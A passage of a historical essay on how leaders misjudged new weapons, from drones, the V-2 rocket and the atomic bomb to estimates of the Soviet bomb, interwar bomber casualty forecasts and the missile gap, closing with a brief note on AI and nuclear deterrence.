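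Michael Horowitz, another specialist in military technology, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz* that war is increasingly different but that not everything has changed. He is wary of the word "revolutionary", which people used freely in the 1990s, when precision-guided weapons came to public notice and experts debated a "revolution in military affairs".

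The clearest American mistake was underestimating how widely drones would spread. The United States had flown armed drones for two decades, and a strategy it launched in 2014 counted on robotics and AI to make up for larger Chinese and Russian forces. Scharre writes that this persuaded officials they could secure a lasting advantage. Instead, the parts for small drones came from a hobby market that the Chinese company DJI dominates. Iran also became a large producer and supplied thousands of drones to Russia, which then built tens of thousands more to Iranian designs.

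By 2023 American officials had largely accepted that cheap drones mattered, and the slow procurement since then looks more like institutional lag than misperception. The Replicator programme was meant to field thousands of low-cost autonomous systems quickly, starting that year, but produced only hundreds. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000. The Pentagon has since committed more than $1 billion to produce 340,000 drones by 2027, and the army wants at least a million by 2028. The military also has interceptors that cost about $15,000 and $125,000 each, but not yet enough.

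Militaries that buy drones will still have to decide how to fight with them. *How to Lose the Drone War*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that American leaders first need a new theory of victory, an account of how drones would help the country achieve its strategic aims. Scharre also considers methods more important than equipment. He cites a study in which Biddle found that the opponents in land wars from 1956 to 1992 were on average less than three years apart in military technology. He adds that commanders may soon direct thousands of drones at once and will have to work out what kind of orders to give a swarm.

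## Weapons about to arrive: the V-2 and the atomic bomb

During the Second World War, British and American leaders had to judge two weapons that nobody had yet used, whereas French generals in 1940 and American officials in the 2020s could study the weapons they misjudged. In June 1943, the British government argued about whether a long-range rocket was possible, just over a year before the first German V-2 strikes. Harry Truman heard his first full account of the atomic bomb in April 1945, less than fifteen weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima. Few cases come closer to the position of leaders in a takeoff, who would often be judging technologies due within a year.

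### The argument over the German rocket

The V-2 was about 14 metres long and carried a one-ton warhead some 200 miles. It came down faster than sound, so people near the target had no warning. German army engineers first flew one successfully in October 1942 from Peenemünde, a research station on the Baltic coast.

That December a Danish chemical engineer reported to London that he had overheard two men in Berlin discussing a rocket with five tons of explosive. In March 1943 hidden microphones recorded a captured German general, Wilhelm von Thoma, telling a fellow prisoner about rocket trials. Thoma knew he was near London, and because he had heard no explosions he supposed the programme was running late. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, had a junior minister, Duncan Sandys, investigate. In June R. V. Jones, who headed scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, found a finned cylinder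 roughly 35 feet long in an aerial photograph of Peenemünde.

Lord Cherwell, a physicist and Churchill's closest scientific adviser, did not believe in the rocket. At a cabinet committee on 29 June he argued that it would have to be enormous and would be very hard to launch or aim. He suggested that the cylinders were dummies, meant to distract the British from something more practical, such as a pilotless aircraft.

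Cherwell reasoned from the rockets Britain had. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, a rocket's final speed is v = u × ln(M/m), where u is the speed of its exhaust, M its mass at launch and m its mass once the fuel is gone. British rockets burned cordite, a solid propellant. The whole charge burned inside the casing, so the casing had to be thick, heavy steel. If fuel makes up a quarter of the launch mass, the final speed is u × ln(1/0.75), or about 0.29u. British experts who calculated on this basis concluded that the rocket would weigh sixty tons or more, and Cherwell was right that a rocket that heavy was hardly credible.

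The V-2 burned alcohol and liquid oxygen, which pumps drove from thin, light tanks into a small combustion chamber. Only the chamber had to withstand high pressure, so fuel could make up about 70 percent of the launch mass. With an exhaust speed of u, this gives a final speed of u × ln(1/0.3), or 1.2u. The same exhaust therefore produces about four times the speed and, because range grows roughly with the square of speed, about 17 times the range.

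Cherwell could have learned this earlier by asking an obvious expert in England, so his disbelief was a misperception about capability. Isaac Lubbock, an oil company engineer, had been testing a motor that burned petrol and liquid oxygen, and the Ministry of Supply, where Sandys was a minister, was paying for the work. That autumn, Lubbock explained to officials how a liquid-fuelled rocket could reach London.

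Jones had studied under Cherwell at Oxford. Much of what people know about their disagreement comes from Jones's memoir, *Most Secret War* (1978), in which he comes out well. Jones reasoned from the intelligence rather than from British engineering. Several independent sources described a rocket, and a photograph now showed one. He also thought the Germans had no reason to stage a hoax, because a convincing one would lead the British to bomb Peenemünde, which was plainly a real and important research station.

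The committee decided to bomb it. Nearly 600 aircraft attacked on the night of 17 August 1943, and 40 did not return. The raid killed several hundred people, many of them foreign labourers. It is usually estimated to have delayed the rocket by about two months, though historians dispute the figure. In October, Cherwell still doubted that the rocket existed and called it a "mare's nest". The government had acted without waiting for its experts to agree, which was sensible because the possible loss was so large.

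Nobody in London had good figures for the rocket until the summer of 1944, when British intelligence obtained wreckage from Sweden and Poland. By late August Jones estimated that the rocket weighed about 12 tons and carried a warhead of about one ton. On 7 September Sandys told reporters that, except possibly for a few last shots, the battle of London was over. The next evening a V-2 landed in Chiswick, in west London, and killed three people.

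Cherwell had also objected, correctly, that the rocket would be a poor weapon even if it worked, because a bomber could carry several times as much explosive and fly again. More than a thousand V-2s hit Britain and killed about 2,750 people, between two and three per rocket. Germany fired around 3,000 V-2s, mostly at London and Antwerp, with about 3,000 tons of explosive in total. The Royal Air Force dropped more than 4,800 tons on Dortmund in one day in March 1945. Michael Neufeld, in *The Rocket and the Reich* (1995), put the cost of the programme at about two billion marks and judged it as heavy a burden on Germany as the atomic bomb was on the much larger American economy.

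Cherwell was also right about the pilotless aircraft, which began to hit London in June 1944 as the V-1. Many who believed in the rocket had expected a warhead of five or ten tons. They were right that the rocket would arrive, which Cherwell had doubted, but he was right that it would do less damage than they expected.

### Bohr's visit to Churchill

Cherwell's case against the rocket was valid only if the warhead carried ordinary explosive. He already knew that another kind might be possible, because he had been advising Churchill on the atomic bomb since 1941. He was present when Niels Bohr came to Downing Street to discuss the bomb on 16 May 1944. Bohr, a Danish physicist who had helped to explain nuclear fission, had escaped from occupied Denmark the year before and had since visited Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists were designing the bomb.

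Bohr believed the bomb would change relations between countries as well as the way they fought. Any advanced country could work out the physics, so Britain and the United States could not keep the weapon to themselves for long. If they told the Soviet Union about it before using it, without giving technical details, the three countries might be able to agree on controls. He expected distrust and an arms race if they said nothing.

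The meeting lasted about half an hour and went badly. Bohr spoke quietly and at length, and Churchill and Cherwell spent part of the time arguing with each other. By Jones's account, Churchill said the new bomb was "just going to be bigger than our present bombs" and did not change the principles of war. He expected to settle any post-war problems with Franklin Roosevelt. When Bohr asked if he could write to him, Churchill said he would be honoured, as long as the letter was not about politics.

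Churchill had probably grasped the bomb's importance quite well, and brushed Bohr aside because he disliked the proposal and did not trust the man. Taken literally, his answer was a serious misjudgment of the bomb's strategic implications, but it does not fit what he said elsewhere. According to the US Department of Energy's official history, *First Steps Toward International Control*, he had earlier warned that unless Britain and America cooperated, the Germans or the Russians could get the bomb first and use it for "international blackmail", which would make no sense if he thought it was just a slightly larger bomb. He also wanted Britain and America to hold a monopoly that would secure the peace after the war.

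Churchill and Bohr disagreed partly about values and partly about facts. Churchill did not want to share anything with Stalin, and better information might not have changed that. But his policy also depended on how long the monopoly would last, and Bohr had the better argument on that question.

Roosevelt met Bohr in August and seemed sympathetic. But in September he and Churchill signed an agreement at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, in which they rejected any suggestion of telling the world about the bomb so that countries could agree on how to control it. They added that officials should make sure Bohr was leaking nothing to the Russians. Churchill wrote to Cherwell that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least made to see that he was close to committing a mortal crime.

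It is uncertain whether Bohr's plan would have worked. Stalin's spies had already told him about the bomb, and he had started a small project of his own. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever Western leaders told him. Bohr's correct prediction of the arms race does not mean that frankness would have prevented it.

Some American officials were reaching similar conclusions. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, met Roosevelt a few days after the Hyde Park agreement, which Roosevelt had not shown him. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush worried that a tight Anglo-American monopoly would push Russia into "extraordinary efforts" to develop the weapon secretly, and perhaps lead to a clash twenty years later. Bush and James Conant, a chemist who helped direct the research, then wrote to Henry Stimson, the secretary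 of war. They thought the Soviets could have a bomb in three or four years, and proposed an international body with free access to every atomic laboratory and plant. According to the Department of Energy, neither Bush nor Stimson passed the proposal on to Roosevelt.

### Truman, Leahy and the Interim Committee

Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. His successor, Harry Truman, had come across the bomb project as a senator investigating war spending, and had agreed in 1943 to leave it alone when Stimson asked. He learned little more as vice-president. In Truman's first days as president, James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told him something about the weapon. He got a full briefing on 25 April from Stimson and General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project, but still did not know about the Hyde Park agreement. He had 90 days from that briefing to decide what to tell Stalin.

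The technical forecasts he received were very good. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945), written for the briefing, predicted an explosion equal to between 5,000 and 20,000 tons of TNT. Groves also expected the first uranium bomb to be ready about 1 August (Burr, 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). An American aircraft dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August, and it exploded with the force of some 15,000 tons. The Nagasaki bomb, dropped three days later, was equal to about 21,000 tons.

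After Bush explained to Truman how the atomic bomb worked, Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, called it "the biggest fool thing we have ever done." Speaking, he said, as an expert in explosives, Leahy predicted that it would never go off. His remark is much better sourced than Foch's about aeroplanes. According to the U.S. Army's history of the decision to use the bomb, Truman recorded the remark in his memoirs, and Leahy admitted the error in his own.

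Leahy knew about chemical explosives, but fission works differently. Physicists had first sustained a nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, and by April 1945 they trusted the design of the uranium bomb enough to use it without a full test. The plutonium bomb was more complicated, and doubting it was reasonable until the first one exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July. Leahy apparently still had doubts after that. His mistake had little effect because nobody else in authority shared it and the work continued.

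Truman agreed to Stimson's request for a committee to consider the larger questions. The Interim Committee included Stimson as chairman, Byrnes as Truman's representative, Bush, Conant and a few other officials. It met eight times from 9 May 1945, according to the Nuclear Museum. Stimson saw the bomb as more than a larger weapon, and opened by calling it a "revolutionary change in the relations of man to the universe" that might either secure the peace or destroy its makers.

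But this did not settle what to do about the Soviet Union, and the members' advice on that question followed their guesses about how long the Soviets would take to build a bomb. Bush and Conant, who guessed three or four years, wanted to exchange scientific information under international control. Groves told the committee it would take twenty years, and thought the bomb would give the United States a long-term military and diplomatic advantage. Byrnes wanted to build bombs as fast as possible and use the monopoly to make the Soviets easier to deal with. A government can gain a good deal from exploiting a monopoly that will last twenty years, but it may get very little in return for antagonising its rival if the monopoly will last only three or four.

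Stimson told an assistant in May that America held a "royal straight flush". Historians still argue about how much such hopes influenced the decision to bomb Japan. Gar Alperovitz gave them great weight, while Robert Maddox denied that Truman timed his meeting with Stalin to exploit the bomb.

The committee settled on a compromise. It recommended using the bomb against Japan without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. It also wanted the United States to stay ahead in atomic weapons while seeking political agreements with the Soviet Union. Most members admitted that the secret would not last long. At the urging of Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists, the committee advised Truman on 21 June to tell Stalin that the weapon existed and perhaps to suggest later talks about controlling it.

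### What Stalin knew at Potsdam

Truman met Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam, outside Berlin, in July. On the evening of the 24th he walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and mentioned that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not say it was atomic or suggest any talks. Stalin answered that he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would use it against Japan.

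Byrnes was surprised that Stalin showed so little interest, and concluded that Stalin had not understood the weapon's importance. Macmillan's *What Happened at Potsdam*, an extract from the historian Michael Gordin's book *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), traces this belief through Byrnes's memoirs. In 1947 he supposed that Stalin had thought it improper to ask questions. By 1958 he had heard that Soviet spies might have told Stalin about the July test, but he still believed that Stalin had not grasped the bomb's importance. Truman was even surer, and told an interviewer in 1959 that Stalin "knew no more about it than the man in the moon".

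In fact, Stalin had known about the American bomb project for years. Marshal Georgii Zhukov, who was with him at Potsdam, recalled that Stalin took his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, aside that evening and said they must talk to Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, about speeding up the work. Zhukov and Molotov both saw Truman's remark as an attempt to intimidate them. Their accounts date from much later, and Molotov claimed to have joined a conversation in which nobody else noticed him. But the Soviet archives confirm that Stalin knew a good deal about the American bomb.

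Byrnes and Truman understood their own weapon but were wrong about how well Stalin understood it. Stalin was hiding what he knew, so they could hardly have told from his reaction, but they had other evidence. Stimson had told Roosevelt at the end of 1944 that the Russians were spying on the project, although he thought they had not yet learned much. Averell Harriman, the ambassador in Moscow, realised within two weeks of the conversation that Stalin had known about the bomb. On 7 August Molotov told him, with what looked like a smirk, that Americans could keep a secret when they wanted to.

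Truman mistakenly thought he was telling an uninformed ally as little as he decently could. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa has pointed out that Stalin, who already knew the rest, learned mainly that Truman was keeping it from him. Gordin argued that the conversation gave Stalin a reason to hurry, which is roughly what Bush had feared the year before. The bombing of Hiroshima two weeks later would probably have had the same effect anyway.

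### Guessing the date of the Soviet bomb

After Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked, Americans began to ask when the Soviet Union would have one. The Soviets tested their first on 29 August 1949. By then officials and scientists had predicted dates from 1947 to 1970, and Truman, according to Houghton (2014) in *(W)Archives*, had thought the Soviets would never match the American achievement.

Groves knew more about building a bomb than anyone, and he gave some of the longest estimates. In September 1945 he told the War Department that the Soviets would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need five to twenty years, depending on its effort. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would need fifteen to twenty years if they worked in complete secrecy. According to the State Department's *Minutes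 of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), Byrnes said in October that he was "in closest agreement" with Groves's views and that it was too early to discuss international cooperation.

Groves had asked the companies that built his plants. A senior man at DuPont told him in May 1945 that Soviet workers had let the machinery in a Moscow ammonia plant "pound itself to death", and that the Soviets would not live long enough to build a plant like DuPont's at Hanford, in Washington State, which made plutonium. On 1 June four industrialists spoke to the Interim Committee:

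- Walter Carpenter of DuPont said that a plant like Hanford would take the Soviets at least four or five years, even if they had the basic plans.
- James White of Tennessee Eastman doubted that they could make precise enough equipment to separate uranium by the electromagnetic method his company used.
- George Bucher of Westinghouse thought they might have a small electromagnetic plant in nine months with German help, and a full one in three years at the earliest.
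- James Rafferty of Union Carbide gave them at least ten years to build a gas diffusion plant, another way of separating uranium, including five just to develop the fine barriers it needed.

*The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 1999) reports that the committee came to believe the United States had a lead of three to ten years in production facilities. But the Soviets needed only one of these methods to make a bomb. Rafferty's ten-year estimate hardly mattered if a plutonium plant would take four or five years, and the first Soviet bomb did use plutonium. Carpenter's lower figure of four years, counted from the day he spoke, ended in June 1949.

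Many physicists had known their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them capable of building a bomb. Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American project, told Congress in October 1945 that it might take them six years. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz published an estimate of five years in 1946, after considering each country's motives, talent, industry and access to uranium. Others were less worried. Arthur Compton, who had run the wartime plutonium research, said in 1948 that the Soviets would need at least four more years and that he would not be surprised if they had no bomb before 1970. Oppenheimer wrote the same year that they would not have one "for a long time to come", which he later called a bad guess.

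Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, found that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates of how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb, and that the shorter estimates were closer, though still too long. A few, however, were too short, since the first Soviet test came in August 1949. Bush and Conant's estimate of three or four years, made in September 1944, ran out by September 1948, and Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican senator, guessed "perhaps two years" in December 1945.

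The newly created Central Intelligence Agency was responsible for the government's best estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how that estimate changed. In October 1946 the agency's analysts gave a range of 1950 to 1953, which they called educated guesswork. Over the next two years their estimates became more precise but less accurate. Their last forecast, issued five days before the Soviet test, still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date.

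| Who | When | Estimate | Date implied | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 3 or 4 years | 1947–48 | 1 to 2 years too early |
| Groves | May 1945 | 20 years | 1965 | about 16 years too late |
| Interim Committee | June 1945 | 3 to 10 years | 1948–55 | range includes the true date |
| Szilard | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 | about 2 years too late |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | 1960–65 | 11 to 16 years too late |
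| Vandenberg | December 1945 | 2 years | 1947 | nearly 2 years too early |
| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 | about 2 years too late |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | 1950–53 | 4 months to 4 years too late |
| CIA | December 1947 | doubtful before 1953 | 1953 or later | over 3 years too late |
| Compton | May 1948 | at least 4 years | 1952 or later | nearly 3 years too late, or more |
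| CIA | July 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950 or 1953 | 10 months or nearly 4 years too late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | by January 1951 | January 1951 | 16 months too late |

Langan Riekhof and Lin wrote that the Soviet test came "at least five years earlier" than intelligence estimates had anticipated. They cited the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a memorandum to Truman dated 6 July 1948, but it does not support that figure. It gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The test came about ten months before the first date and three years and ten months before the second. Groves's estimate was wrong by much more than five years, but it was not an intelligence estimate.

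Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, exaggerated in the other direction. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the test in early September, and he reported it to Truman on September 9. Burr recounts in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that Hillenkoetter then maintained that the agency had not been taken by surprise, because it was wrong by only "a few months". This was fair only if one counted from mid-1950, a date his own memorandum had presented as barely possible.

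#### Uranium

Most of the CIA's analysts on the subject were physicists and engineers, many from the wartime bomb project. They had hoped to follow Soviet work through published papers, but the Soviets published almost nothing useful. So the analysts turned to uranium, which they thought they could measure. The United States and its partners controlled 97 percent of the world's known supply, including some ore that was more than half uranium, while Soviet ore was often only one or two percent.

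The shortage was real and slowed the Soviets down, but it was a shortage only of known uranium deposits. Before the war uranium was used mainly as a yellow pigment, so few people had looked for it. It proved to be fairly plentiful, and by 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits that the prewar surveys had missed.

The analysts had a strong clue that their figures were wrong. A chemical engineer at a factory in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the factory was making distilled calcium, a metal the Soviets could use to extract pure uranium. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. So much calcium of that purity had no other use. Shipping papers later showed some of it going to a uranium plant near Moscow, and wartime photographs of the factory supported the engineer's account.

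That much calcium could have produced up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts accepted that this pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they set the idea aside because they thought the known Soviet reserves of 2,200 tons could not support them. But by their own figures, the reserves would have lasted three years at that rate. A uranium shortage would have limited the number of Soviet bombs more than it delayed the first one. The memorandum of July 1948 supports this. Its writers had learned that Soviet reserves were larger than they thought, and they raised their estimate of how many bombs the Soviets might build to at most 20 or 50 by 1955, but they kept the date of the first at mid-1953.

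#### The American timetable

Steury blamed much of the failure on the analysts' habit of using American experience as a timetable, but their worst case of June 1947 suggests that the timetable was quite good. They assumed that the Soviets had just reached the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942, when the first reactor started. The American bomb test had followed 31 months later, so they added 31 months to June 1947 and gave January 1950 as the absolute lower limit for a Soviet bomb. The first Soviet reactor had in fact started on 25 December 1946, and the bomb followed 32 months later. The analysts were nearly right about the pace but dated the reactor stage about five months too late.

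They then dropped this estimate because they assumed that Western export controls had left Soviet plants short of equipment, and because they had heard that the Soviet leadership was disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. The leadership's impatience was weak evidence that the project would take another six years. Given the evidence from Bitterfeld, naming 1953 as the most probable date was a misperception, and a worse one than the range of 1950 to 1953 that the agency had given when it knew almost nothing.

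#### Industry

Groves was right that Soviet industry was poor and damaged by war, and Gordin wrote that every obstacle Groves named did hold the Soviets back. But Groves had estimated what the Soviet economy could do under normal circumstances and, according to Gordin, had failed to account for Stalin. As a dictator, Stalin could take labour and materials from a hungry population, strip factories out of eastern Europe and keep the project supplied regardless of the hardship this caused.

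He also assumed that the Soviets would have to repeat everything the Americans had done, an error Houghton calls mirror-imaging. In June 1948 Groves told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not build a bomb within ten years of the war's end even if the United States had sent them complete blueprints. He noted that one part of the project alone had 12,000 construction drawings. But the Americans had built several kinds of plant at once because they did not know which would work. Anyone who came later could choose among them, and knew from the start that a bomb was possible. American officials later underestimated China's progress in AI too, until DeepSeek's R1 appeared in 2025.

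#### Espionage

The Soviets did have something close to blueprints. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was a close copy of that bomb. Carpenter had assumed in his estimate of four or five years that the Soviets would have the basic plans for a plant, so he allowed for more Soviet knowledge than most later estimates did.

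Gordin found that none of the well-known estimates explicitly allowed for spying, partly because the evidence was secret. Groves knew the most about the spying but seems not to have considered it. Yet officials knew it had taken place. A Soviet cipher clerk, Igor Gouzenko, had defected in Canada in September 1945 with papers that exposed a British physicist on the project. But the CIA's analysts thought espionage could not help a country without good uranium ore. In July 1950, almost a year after the Soviet test and six months after Fuchs had confessed, they still held that the Soviets had gained nothing from it.

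#### What "having the bomb" meant

Some of the estimates are hard to compare because forecasters were predicting different things. A forecast of five years might refer to understanding the design, running a reactor, testing a bomb or owning enough bombs to fight a war. "Five years" was also a popular answer in 1945, 1947 and 1949, though the number should have shrunk as time passed. Gordin thought the apparent agreement reassured people who had reached the same number for different and sometimes contradictory reasons. In 1946 *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the basis of an American plan for international control, accepted that opinions could validly differ about when other countries would catch up, and said only that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years.

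Stalin's own officials could not name a date either. In February 1945 his foreign intelligence chief reported that a first bomb would take at least one year and at most five, and it took four and a half. The Soviets had access to their own laboratories, yet their range was wider than the one the CIA started with, so an American who was uncertain by a few years had not necessarily judged badly.

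## Threats that were overestimated

The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb sooner than American analysts expected, and within ten years they were predicting Soviet missiles too early. A government that overestimates a weapon may spend money on the wrong defences, give in to a threat its rival could not carry out, or frighten that rival by arming against it. Britain in the 1930s is one of the best-documented cases, because officials made numerical estimates of the damage German bombers would do.

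### The bomber

On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombing, and that "the bomber will always get through". At the time he held a cabinet post without major duties but led the largest party in the governing coalition, according to Airminded (2007), a site on the history of air power. People sometimes mistakenly say he was prime minister.

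Baldwin supported the claim with some geometry (Hansard, 1932). Bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so a town's defenders would have to search tens or hundreds of cubic miles of air, often in cloud. Measured from the ground up to 20,000 feet, 100 cubic miles of air covers only about 26 square miles of ground, roughly five miles by five. Pilots in 1932 had to find bombers by eye, with some help from listeners on the ground, so he was broadly right about the defences of the time. He concluded that the only defence was to kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy.

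Baldwin's remedy was to abolish air forces and put civil aviation under international control, since airliners could carry bombs too. The Spectator (1932) called the speech "a psychological triumph" but thought it left the practical argument unresolved. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2008) calls it one of the most misunderstood famous speeches. Airminded's *It’s that quote again — II* (2019) describes a later debate in which Baldwin qualified the phrase, saying that some bombers would always get through but that a strong defence might make an attacker wonder if the effort was worthwhile. Nobody in that debate disputed the original claim.

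Within a few years, radar weakened the claim that bombers would always get through. Early in 1935 the Air Ministry asked Robert Watson-Watt, a radio scientist, whether a radio beam could work as a death ray. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that it could not, but that radio waves could detect aircraft. By the summer of 1940 a chain of radar stations was helping controllers direct fighters to incoming aircraft. The Germans then switched mainly to night attacks, and most of their bombers did get through.

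The government's casualty forecasts had a weaker basis than Baldwin's geometry. *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), traces them to 1924, when the Air Staff used the German raids of 1917–18 to derive a figure of fifty casualties per ton of bombs. Whenever the air force raised its estimate of the tonnage Germany could drop, officials multiplied the new estimate by fifty. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the fifty came from. After raids on Barcelona in March 1938, in which 42 tons reportedly caused 3,000 casualties, the Air Raid Precautions Department raised the multiplier to 72.

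In 1937 a government committee assumed that an attack would last sixty days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000. At fifty casualties per ton, 1.8 million casualties imply 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day. In a later chapter, *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss compared the forecasts with the record.

| | Forecast of 1937 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Length of attack | 60 days | 2,019 days from first bomb to last |
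| Weight of bombs | 36,000 tons (implied) | about 71,000 tons |
| Killed | 600,000 | about 60,000 |
| Injured | 1,200,000 | about 235,000 |
| Killed per ton | 16.7 | about 0.85 |

Twice the forecast weight of bombs killed a tenth of the forecast number of people, so the forecast of deaths per ton was about twenty times too high. This comparison is a little unfair because the planners were thinking of cities, and many German bombs fell on open country. In night raids on large British cities, a ton of high explosive killed four or five people, which makes the forecast for a city three to four times too high. The planners also expected Germany to drop the bombs over a much shorter period. *Appendix 7* of the same history estimates that 34,870 tons fell on the whole country in 1940, about as much as the committee had assumed would fall in two months.

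Some of the gap arose because shelters and evacuation saved lives, and because Germany did not attack London at the outbreak of war, which gave the government a year to prepare. Titmuss thought the gap was too wide to explain on technical grounds alone. He blamed uncritical use of the evidence from 1917–18, a lack of research on what bombs did, and an exaggerated view of German strength. The government could have tested bombs on buildings, so the multiplier was a misperception of capability, although planning for the worst was part of the officials' job.

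British officials prepared for mass deaths and panic, but the mass panic never came. The Home Office considered mass burials and burning bodies in lime, because coffins would have needed 20 million square feet of timber a month. The Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms. London's police commissioner asked for 17,000 regular troops to control crowds leaving the city. A committee of psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which meant three or four million people.

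The same officials underestimated the number of people who would lose their homes. A ton of high explosive on a large city damaged ten houses beyond repair and made another 25 temporarily uninhabitable. The bombs drove about 35 people from their homes for every civilian they killed. By June 1941 about 2,250,000 people had been homeless at some point. The authorities had expected mass deaths and hysteria, and they were short of places to house the homeless.

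### Munich

On 24 September 1938, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told his cabinet that he had flown home from Germany along the Thames and imagined a German bomber on the same course. Six days later he signed the Munich agreement, which gave Germany part of Czechoslovakia. Churchill later wrote, in a passage Titmuss quotes, that ministers in this period "had to imagine the most frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter in London" if they quarrelled with Hitler.

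Historians disagree about how much this fear shaped British policy. In *The Shadow of the Bomber* (1980), Uri Bialer argued that it influenced policy from 1932 onwards. Williamson Murray, in *The Change in the European Balance of Power* (1984), argued that the German air force could not have mounted a serious bombing campaign against Britain in 1938. In September of that year, one of its commanders, Helmuth Felmy, reported that a war of annihilation against England was out of the question with the means he had. R. A. C. Parker, in *Chamberlain and Appeasement* (1993), put more weight on Chamberlain's convictions. He thought Chamberlain believed in appeasement and turned down available alternatives.

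The events of 1939 partly support Parker. Official casualty forecasts were no lower by then, yet Britain declared war. But its radar and fighters had improved, and ministers may have felt safer even while their departments were still ordering burial forms. Fear of the bomber probably made it much easier for Chamberlain to defend a policy he already wanted.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It weighed 184 pounds and did little except transmit a radio signal. President Dwight Eisenhower told reporters five days later that the satellite itself did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota", though he accepted that it showed the Soviets had a very powerful rocket. Officials had told him that the US Army could have launched a satellite a year or more earlier. They also pointed out that Sputnik had passed over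 other countries without protest, which set a useful precedent because the United States was planning spy satellites.

Many politicians and journalists saw the launch of Sputnik as a military defeat. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, said the United States had lost a battle more important than Pearl Harbor. In November 1957, a panel of experts under H. Rowan Gaither warned Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground by 1959. Yanek Mieczkowski argued in *Eisenhower's Sputnik Moment* (2013) that politicians and the press created much of the alarm.

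The alarmed were right about the rocket. The R-7 that put Sputnik into orbit was an intercontinental ballistic missile, and the Soviets had tested it successfully in August. The mistake was to assume that a country with one such missile would soon have hundreds. Estimates of the Soviet force for 1961 shrank as the year came closer:

| Who | When | Soviet intercontinental missiles expected |
|---|---|---|
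| Joseph Alsop, a newspaper columnist | August 1958 | 1,000 in 1961 |
| US intelligence agencies | August 1958 | 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| US intelligence agencies | February 1960 | 140 to 200 in mid-1961 |
| US intelligence agencies | June 1961 | 50 to 100 at the time |
| US intelligence agencies | September 1961 | 10 to 25 at the time |

Historians now usually estimate that the Soviet Union had about four intercontinental missiles ready to fire in 1961. The R-7 needed a huge, exposed launch pad and took hours to prepare, so Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, built very few and waited for better missiles. In public, he boasted that factories were turning out rockets like sausages.

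The analysts of 1958 had estimated what Soviet industry could build if the leadership ordered an all-out effort, and readers took this as a forecast of what it would build. Eisenhower had better evidence than his critics. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found no missile bases beyond the test range. But they had covered only part of the country by May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down and the flights stopped, so the photographs were only weak evidence that there were no other bases. Pictures from the first spy satellites brought the estimate down in September 1961. Newspaper readers did not have the U-2 evidence, and Eisenhower could not share it without revealing the flights, so their fear was not especially unreasonable given what they knew.

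Eisenhower also misjudged the satellite. He saw it as a technical matter and was slow to realise how much it would impress people at home and abroad. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no gap, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for being so far behind.

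### AI and nuclear deterrence

In a November 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said they doubted that AI would end nuclear deterrence. They argued that deterrence limits even powerful countries. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia on the matters Russia cares about most. AI would remove this limit only if it let one country find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons, cut them off from their commanders, or shoot down whatever was launched.

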